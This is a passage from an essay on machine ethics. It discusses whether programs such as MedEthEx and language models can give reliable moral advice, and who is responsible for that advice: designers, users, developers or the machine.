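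People can accept JEREMY's total and still ask whether the action is right. This does not rule out such a program, because its builder needs only a measure that reliably goes along with goodness, not a definition of it. Moore allowed that all good things might share some other property, and objected only to treating that property as goodness itself. The builder still needs reasons to think the measure is reliable, and MedEthEx relies on the agreement of ethicists. Its team took the program's answers from a book by Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock and from the team's own ethicist, whose views it considered representative.

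Anderson and Anderson consider the possibility that ethicists disagree. They reply that most ethicists reject relativism, the view that ethical dilemmas have no single correct answers, because nobody could then criticise a society whose majority approves of terrible things. They also expect that coding a dilemma precisely will either help to resolve a dispute or show exactly what it is about. Where there is no consensus, they think machines should probably not act.

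The last of these is sensible as a precaution, but their case against relativism is a problem for using consensus as a standard. They mention that people now generally accept that slavery is wrong but once did not. A program trained on the earlier consensus would have learned to defend slavery, and would have scored perfectly on the remaining cases. LaCroix and Luccioni (2025) are more pessimistic about such scores. In *Metaethical perspectives on ‘benchmarking’ AI ethics*, they argue that attempts to benchmark the ethics of AI systems fail and will continue to fail, and they would rather discuss values than ethics. On that approach, MedEthEx's success in 14 out of 14 cases measures how well it matches the values of certain bioethicists, which may be all a hospital wants from it, but does not show that its answers are morally correct.

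### Does a judge need feelings?

Whitby also cites the neurologist Antonio Damasio, who concluded that people who lack emotion make the same bad decisions repeatedly, or cannot decide in time. The argument against machines is that good decisions depend on emotion, so computers, which have none, will judge badly. But Damasio's evidence is about human brains. Evolution may have given people emotions to narrow down their options and help them learn from mistakes, and a program might do both by other means. The Andersons make this reply, and add that strong emotion often prevents people from following their moral principles. They accept that humans need empathy to take account of suffering, but think engineers could train a machine to do so without feeling anything.

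An advisor can also rely on its user's feelings. In MedEthEx, a nurse who knows what pain is enters harm as a number. A user's feelings are less help to a machine that has to detect suffering on its own.

The argument from consciousness is harder to answer because it is about understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* explains that the philosopher John Searle accepted that machines can compute, but held that no machine, however complex, will have the consciousness or mind that understanding requires. Functionalists reply that a mind does not depend on any particular material and could develop in silicon if the system were complex enough. A moral version of Searle's argument would add that nobody can make a moral judgement without understanding why suffering matters.

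Even if all of this is true, it does not show that a machine's verdicts must be wrong. MedEthEx matched the ethicists without understanding anything about cancer or death. Torrance (2014), whose earlier paper on consciousness in artificial agents Whitby cites, asks which machines merit ethical consideration, either as agents or as beings that others can wrong. He quotes the remark that machine ethics and machine consciousness are "joined at the hip". This may be true of machines that are moral agents, but an advisor does not have to be one. Susan Anderson draws a similar distinction in *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson et al., 2021), where she explains that she and her husband are trying to build explicit ethical agents, which lack the qualities of full ethical agents.

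Understanding does matter when a case doesn't fit the categories. Suppose a patient refuses an expensive treatment because paying for it would cost her children their home. MedEthEx has numbers for harm and benefit to the patient but none for her children, so it would give its usual advice. A human adviser who knew *why* the principle was right would see that something was missing. Anderson and Anderson propose that when two cases have the same numbers but ethicists recommend different actions, the builders should add another duty or a finer scale. This could work well over time, but it relies on an ethicist noticing the problem, and the first such patients would already have received the wrong advice.

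### Can a machine face a dilemma?

Drew McDermott treats temptations as typical dilemmas. He attributes them to the "idiosyncratic architecture of the human brain", and so doubts that anybody will build a machine complex enough to act morally or immorally. Anderson and Anderson answer that few ethicists would accept his definition of a dilemma, because a dilemma is usually a situation where somebody does not know which action is right. MedEthEx deals with this kind of dilemma.

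McDermott's other reason for doubt applies more directly to advisors. In *What Matters to a Machine?*, McDermott (2011) argues that automating ethical behaviour requires "solving all of AI", and that even this might not be enough. An advisor has to recognise which facts of a case matter before it can apply a principle to them. MedEthEx avoided this problem by asking its user. Language models can now read a patient's story in ordinary prose and pick out the relevant facts, so this is much less difficult than it was in 2011.

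Robert Sparrow's doubts go beyond a machine's authority to give moral advice, discussed earlier. *On the Possibility of Moral Machines* (Gogoshin, 2023), a reply to Sparrow, summarises his view as being that ethics is more personal, and in many ways more subjective, than people in machine ethics generally acknowledge. If so, two people in the same situation might rightly reach different answers, and MedEthEx's calculation does not include who is asking. That would be a serious defect in a program that advised people on whether to leave a marriage, but in a hospital it seems more like a merit, since a patient's treatment should not depend on which nurse is on duty.

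Another worry comes from the theory of computation. Turing showed in 1936 that some well-defined questions have no procedure that answers them in every case. The interviewers in *Towards Moral Machines* ask whether a machine might similarly go back and forth forever between two conflicting duties. Michael Anderson answers that if two duties are so closely matched, the machine can choose either when time is up. He recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky saying, "Ethics is what you do when you run out of time." MedEthEx cannot get stuck, because it only compares a few numbers. More ambitious systems are likely to be limited in practice by how much they can calculate before somebody needs an answer. Stenseke's *How to build nice robots* analyses how computing resources constrain ethical decisions.

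### Predictability without rules

Whitby's remark about predictability applies to language models, which give moral verdicts although nobody has written moral rules into them as engineers wrote rules into expert systems. Developers train them on enormous amounts of text and then adjust their behaviour, sometimes with written principles, but the result is a set of numerical parameters that nobody can read as a list of rules. In the 2021 interview with Anderson and colleagues, Michael Anderson complains that such systems arise "in a black-box fashion from non-vetted data". He finds it hard to see how anybody could ever guarantee that they will behave ethically, and thinks people are unlikely to accept them without a guarantee. There is still no guarantee, but he was wrong about acceptance, given how many people now use chatbots.

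"Predictable" can mean several things here. A system may give the same answer whenever it receives exactly the same input, and engineers can make a language model come close to this by having it always choose the most likely next word. This does little to help a patient, because no two people describe a case in exactly the same words. Predictability is more useful if the answer stays the same when only the wording changes. ChatGPT failed at this in 2022, and the models in the 2026 experiment on the fragility of moral judgement only partly succeeded.

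A hospital might also want to check the answers before the first patient arrives. An ethics committee can review a printout of all 18 MedEthEx cases, but it can only test a language model on a sample of stories and hope that the rest are similar. The model can give reasons for each verdict, and they may be good ones, but they are more text from the same process and may not describe what produced the verdict, whereas MedEthEx's verdicts do come from its rules. On this point Whitby's cautious claim still looks right.

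The comparison is less favourable to rules once it includes the nurse who enters the data. MedEthEx always gives the same recommendation for the same numbers, but two nurses may hear the same patient and enter different numbers. Anderson and colleagues report no test of how consistently different users would code the same case. Researchers can measure a language model's inconsistency in its verdicts because it takes the story itself as input, whereas in MedEthEx the same inconsistency would be hidden in the numbers the nurses enter. A fair test would give the same set of patients' stories to a language model and to a group of nurses using MedEthEx, and compare how often each changed its recommendation when the story came from the patient, the doctor or a relative.

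The two methods could also work together. A language model could read the story and propose the three numbers for each action, a nurse could correct them, and the fixed rules could then give the recommendation. The proposed numbers might still depend on how somebody told the story, but if the model rated a frightened patient's refusal "fully autonomous", the nurse could see that and change it.

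## Who answers for a machine's moral advice?

If a nurse doesn't notice that a number is wrong and a patient is harmed, the nurse, the hospital, the programmers and the ethicists can all blame one another, or the computer. Whitby's question "Should it be done?" is therefore partly about whether anyone will answer for the results.

In the 2011 chapter, Whitby raises the possibility of a ban and asks what sort of controls, if any, would be appropriate. James Moor had raised a similar question in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He wanted to avoid both "computerphilia and computerphobia", and argued that evidence about what computers do, and with what effects, should be a significant part of the assessment. By that standard, the case for banning a benefits program would depend partly on whether claimants fare worse with it than with officials working alone, though somebody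 would still have to decide what counts as faring worse.

More recently, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins argued that the reasons people give for building moral machines do not survive scrutiny. Formosa and Ryan reply in *Making Moral Machines*, working through nine reasons against such machines and seven in favour. They support responsible development for some contexts, and want people to debate particular machines, settings and purposes instead of all moral machines at once. This would help a regulator more than a general verdict would, especially now that a ban on moral advisors would be hard to draft. When Whitby wrote, a moral advisor was usually a program built for that job. People now put moral questions to chatbots that also write letters and correct code, so a ban would have to cover a chatbot's answer to an employee who asks whether to report a colleague. Rules for particular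 uses, such as deciding benefit claims, look more practical.

### The "logical myth"

Whitby warned in 2008 that computers only appear to be free of prejudice. He attributed this appearance to what he called the "logical myth", and said that in practice computers "embody and express the prejudices of their designers". The term "logical myth" suggests a belief that whatever works by logic must be impartial. But logic only ensures that conclusions follow from what the designers put in, so an unfair assumption will consistently produce unfair conclusions.

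The algorithm that awarded exam grades to British pupils in 2020 is a good example. In GoCertify's *'Don't shoot the algorithms', says professional body for IT*, the computing body BCS says the algorithm was based on the assumption that each school's results had to be effectively identical to the previous year's. Under that assumption, if nobody at a school got the top grade in 2019 and one girl earned it in 2020, she would get a lower grade. Whoever chose the formula in effect decided that keeping results steady mattered more than giving her the grade she had earned, even though the formula looks neutral because it is the same for every school and contains nothing about her. This mainly harms good pupils at schools with poor results.

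The case doesn't quite fit Whitby's wording, since the designers need not have been prejudiced against anybody. Bill Mitchell, the director of policy at BCS, said poor communication between government departments had produced an algorithm "woefully different to what politicians wanted", and he thought it damaging to blame an algorithm. He was right that people were at fault, but they include whoever chose the formula.

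Anderson and Anderson quote a related warning from the Royal Academy of Engineering about "smart homes". The Academy feared that programmers would build in their assumptions about users, and it opposed leaving ethical issues to programmers, "either implicitly or explicitly". The implicit cases are harder to catch, because a statistician who ties this year's grades to last year's may sincerely regard that as a technical decision.

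### Pilots, nurses and robots

Whitby puts much of his hope in higher professional standards. In *Automating medicine the ethical way* (2015), he says that much more automation in medicine is probably inevitable, and compares two industries that doctors might learn from. Aviation became safer and more efficient with a very high level of automation, but the industry did not simply build the technology and tell professionals to use it. He thinks that professionals will accept such changes if they take a full part at every stage, and that medicine can learn from how aviation negotiated procedures and responsibility for errors. He uses the IT industry, and AI in particular, as an example of the dangers because its standards of ethics and social responsibility have historically been low.

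He also complains that IT ethics has never settled whether IT professionals are responsible for unreliable technology, or for the mistakes people make because of a poor interface. The interface question is especially relevant to moral advice. Imagine a version of MedEthEx in which the box for "fully autonomous" is already ticked. A nurse with six other patients leaves it ticked, and the program recommends accepting a refusal from a frightened man in severe pain. According to the records, the nurse entered the wrong value. But the designer chose the default and could have expected busy people to leave it unchanged. If the hospital only disciplines the nurse, the default will remain and other nurses could make the same mistake.

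An article from the University of York gives two conditions for holding someone morally responsible for an action. The person must have control over the action and must meet an "epistemic" condition, which concerns what they know. In the hospital example, the nurse had control but may not have noticed the form's default. The designer knew about it but had no say in this man's treatment. Since the nurse better meets the first condition and the designer the second, it seems reasonable for them to share the responsibility, although clinicians bear it alone by default.

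Whitby has also argued that designers are partly responsible for how people behave towards their products. In *Sometimes it's hard to be a robot* (2008), he asks whether people may treat human-like robots in ways that would be wrong towards humans, and how much violent or sexual "abuse" of a robot others should tolerate before they censure the abuser. He also asks whether designers may try to "design out" such abuse, and he wanted professional codes to incorporate the answers urgently. Designing out abuse has something in common with giving moral advice, because a designer who makes a robot discourage its owner from hitting it is trying to improve the owner's conduct, although the owner has not asked for this.

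The UK's *Principles of Robotics*, which Whitby co-wrote, state that humans, not robots, are responsible agents, and that it should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

### Could the machine itself be responsible?

Whitby's fullest argument on this point is in his work with the philosopher Joel Parthemore. Parthemore and Whitby (2012), in *Moral Agency, Moral Responsibility, and Artefacts*, argue that doing the right thing is not enough to make something a moral agent, because a moral agent must do it for the right reasons and by the right means. They set out five requirements:

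- It has a suitable body and lives among other moral agents.
- It is alive in some sense, though it need not be biological in the usual way.
- It has sophisticated concepts, including a concept of morality.
- It is aware of itself as the one who acted.
- It can communicate its moral agency through signs, such as gestures or pictures, if not language.

They consider these conditions necessary but not sufficient, so they don't treat them as a definition. Anyone who thinks a program without life or a body is a moral agent can argue for it, but has to explain why the missing condition doesn't matter.

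Parthemore and Whitby call any pass-or-fail test of moral agency "grossly unethical" because people would draw too many unwarranted conclusions from a failure. They point out that nobody has seriously proposed a general test like this for humans. They would rather map how an agent's moral concepts fit together. For example, someone who understands lying knows that cheating on taxes is a kind of lying, that people lie to cover other lies, and that leaving something out can be a lie. Parthemore and Whitby would also look at whether the agent can move between principles and cases, adapts to new situations, and shows surprise or frustration when somebody violates its moral expectations.

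In 2012 Parthemore and Whitby knew of no artefact that met their standard. Today's language models can explain the difference between lies of omission and commission and apply it to a new case, so some of this evidence no longer separates people from machines as clearly. The case against treating a language model as a moral agent now depends more on life, embodiment and self-awareness. Parthemore and Whitby include life because they accept the cognitive scientist Jordan Zlatev's view that things can have meaning only for a living system, which has a stake in preserving itself. Philosophers still disagree about such requirements, as Formosa and Ryan note, but a hospital need not wait for them to agree. Nobody can make a program pay compensation or strike it off a register, so if the hospital blames the program, the patient has no one to hold to account.

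People may still blame the machine. Parthemore and Whitby think people sometimes ought to treat an artefact *as if* it were a moral agent. They hold that kicking Sony's robot dog AIBO is wrong in a way that kicking a laptop is not, even if it never leads anyone to kick real dogs. This depends on how closely the artefact resembles a living thing in its looks, its behaviour and above all its role. A machine advisor behaves like a trusted human advisor and takes over that role, though it may have no face. By their reasoning, people will be strongly tempted to treat it as responsible for what it recommends.

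They want people to resist this temptation with military robots. They object to the phrase "killed by a drone" because it leaves out the soldier who used it. If possible, people should settle before anything goes wrong how responsibility is divided among the operator, the manufacturer and those who gave the orders. At the time, Whitby was drafting a BCS policy that condemned the use of computers as an excuse for human failings. Under the same rule, a benefits office would replace "The system has found you ineligible" in its letters with "I refused your claim on a program's recommendation" and put a name at the bottom.

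### An advisor with the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu propose a machine moral advisor because, they argue, people lack the time and information to make good moral decisions, drift from their own principles, and often fail to do what they think best. For example, someone who wants to recycle a cup may not know what it is made of or where the contents of a particular bin will go. The advisor would collect such facts and recommend whatever best fits the user's values. If the user had never formulated any, it would ask questions and work out rules from the answers.

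Each piece of advice would in effect be conditional: if these are your principles, you ought to go to that restaurant. Giubilini and Savulescu claim that the advisor would therefore enhance autonomy, because users would choose the ends and get help with the means. A panel of experts would add "moral filters" to stop the advisor from ever recommending killing, for example. Giubilini and Savulescu accept that the filters would give the wrong result in rare emergencies, and think that users who know this are no worse off than they would be without the advisor.

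Klenk (2019) points out that a machine's designers decide which values it uses and how to put them into practice. Responsibility therefore does not divide as neatly as it first seems, with the user answerable for the values, the experts for the filters and the programmers for the facts. Giubilini and Savulescu, for example, praise a phone app that finds restaurants with "sustainable" food, a label its makers apply to humanely raised meat as well as to vegan and vegetarian dishes. A customer who enters "animal welfare" would therefore get the makers' view on whether it is acceptable to eat an animal that had a decent life. The makers could easily let her decide that for herself, but it is harder to see how they could let her make every such decision, including how many chickens' suffering equals that of one cow, without asking her to design the program.

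### Deference and lost skill

Landes, Voinea and Uszkai (2024), in *Rage against the authority machines*, doubt that such an advisor would make anyone a better person. They worry that people who follow advice without understanding it will get less practice in moral judgement and gradually lose the skill. If the advisor then stops working, its users will be no better than before, and perhaps worse.

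They distinguish deference from what they call inspiration. If Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining and she takes his word for it, she defers to him. If he points at the window and she looks, she sees for herself. An "authority machine" would tell a diner to order the vegan pizza, while an "inspiration machine" might ask why she would choose it over the steak.

Many philosophers think it is a mistake to take someone's word on moral matters, though doing so about the weather is harmless. Landes and colleagues collect several reasons. A person who knows that an act is wrong but not why is less able to handle a new case. Good character also takes practice. Iskra Fileva adds that people owe it to their community to use their own judgement, because otherwise nobody will notice when a respected authority is mistaken. Someone who defers also has trouble justifying the decision to the people it affects.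 A benefits official who says "the program recommended it" admits signing the refusal but gives the claimant no reason for it.

The evidence that machine advice erodes moral skill is weak. Landes and colleagues rely on an analogy with satellite navigation, which has weakened people's sense of direction. They also mention research in which professional Go players improved after seeing how AI programs played. Moral advice might have either effect, and much probably depends on whether users study the reasons or only the recommendation.

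Landes and colleagues are a little unfair to Giubilini and Savulescu when they say that an advisor of this kind does not push people to question their values. Giubilini and Savulescu expect it to do so whenever its advice is hard to accept. If it tells a utilitarian to give half her income to charity, she might conclude that utilitarianism demands too much, or she might settle for giving a third. In this example she does think about her principles, but she could also easily weaken unwelcome advice until it suited her. Landes and colleagues may have a stronger point when they suggest that many users will feel their moral work is finished once they have entered their values.

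Landes and colleagues favour "Socratic" advisors that question their users. This would help with understanding, but the designers would still have influence. Landes and colleagues recognise that a question such as "are you sure you want to order steak?" can in practice be a verdict. In the Hong Kong experiment by Teng and colleagues, a persuasive chatbot shifted people's moral ratings through ordinary conversation. The makers of a Socratic advisor would have to answer for the questions it asks, and their influence would be harder to trace because users would believe they had reached the conclusions themselves.

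### Can a machine have moral authority?

Robert Sparrow's objection that machines have not lived a life is weaker when people can check the advice, as the benefits official could with a printed rule. Landes and colleagues describe a case that goes further, in which two coworkers, Sonja and Rahij, have a running joke of greeting each other by saying that the statistics in the latest paper are wrong. One day the joke makes Sonja think back over her draft, and she finds a real mistake. Rahij knew nothing about it and was not even sincere, but she learned something because she could check it herself. Similarly, a chatbot with no experience of grief could remind a man that his sister is grieving too, and he could see that this matters without trusting the chatbot.

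The reply is limited because people seldom examine every remark. As Landes and colleagues observe, Sonja has more reason to recheck her work when a colleague trained in statistics asks about it. An advisor therefore needs enough standing for people to take its suggestions seriously. A machine could gain that standing from a record of useful suggestions, without having lived a life.

When people cannot or will not check advice, it matters whether the advisor can answer for it. Someone who takes a friend's advice on whether to move a parent into a care home can go back to the friend if it turns out badly. The friend may apologise, explain or feel ashamed. A chatbot can produce an apology, but if Parthemore and Whitby are right, nobody can appropriately hold it responsible. A hospital ethics committee that had approved all 18 of MedEthEx's answers could answer for them, but then the authority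 would belong to the committee.

### Advice that nobody wrote

No committee could vouch for a language model's answers in that way. The best argument for excusing the developers begins with the York article's two conditions. When an expert system refuses a claim under the fifty-metre rule, somebody wrote that rule and can explain it. When a chatbot tells an official that a refusal is fair, nobody chose the sentence, and no engineer knew the question would arise. The answer depends on text written by an enormous number of strangers and on how the official described the case. Whitby's phrase about the prejudices of designers fits badly here, since the engineers might be appalled by the answer. Blaming them for each answer would mean holding them responsible for something they neither controlled nor foresaw.

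The best argument on the other side is that developers control a great deal before anyone asks the model a question. They select the training text, adjust the model, test it and release it, and they influence whether it answers moral questions confidently, cautiously or not at all. They can know that some answers will be bad without foreseeing which ones. A brewer who skips inspections is responsible for a contaminated bottle even without knowing which one it is. Parthemore and Whitby quote a similar point from the computer scientist Joanna Bryson, that whether a machine can learn as it acts makes little difference to society "if we allow each other to displace our responsibility onto our creations".

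The brewer argument is convincing for faults that testing can find. Researchers have published evidence that models' moral verdicts change when the same story is told from a different point of view, so developers can no longer claim not to know about that fault. If it contributes to the decision to refuse the woman whose illness comes and goes, the developer shares the blame with the official who signed the decision and the office that let officials consult a chatbot without her side of the story. One party's failure doesn't excuse the others, but the office should answer her appeal because it made the decision.

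The argument for excusing developers is better when no reasonable testing would have found the fault. A man might describe an unusual family quarrel and get a bad answer that nobody could have predicted. Perhaps nobody is to blame, just as nobody may be to blame when a careful friend gives bad advice. The company would still be the only party able to correct the model, and it could owe him that correction even if it had done nothing wrong.
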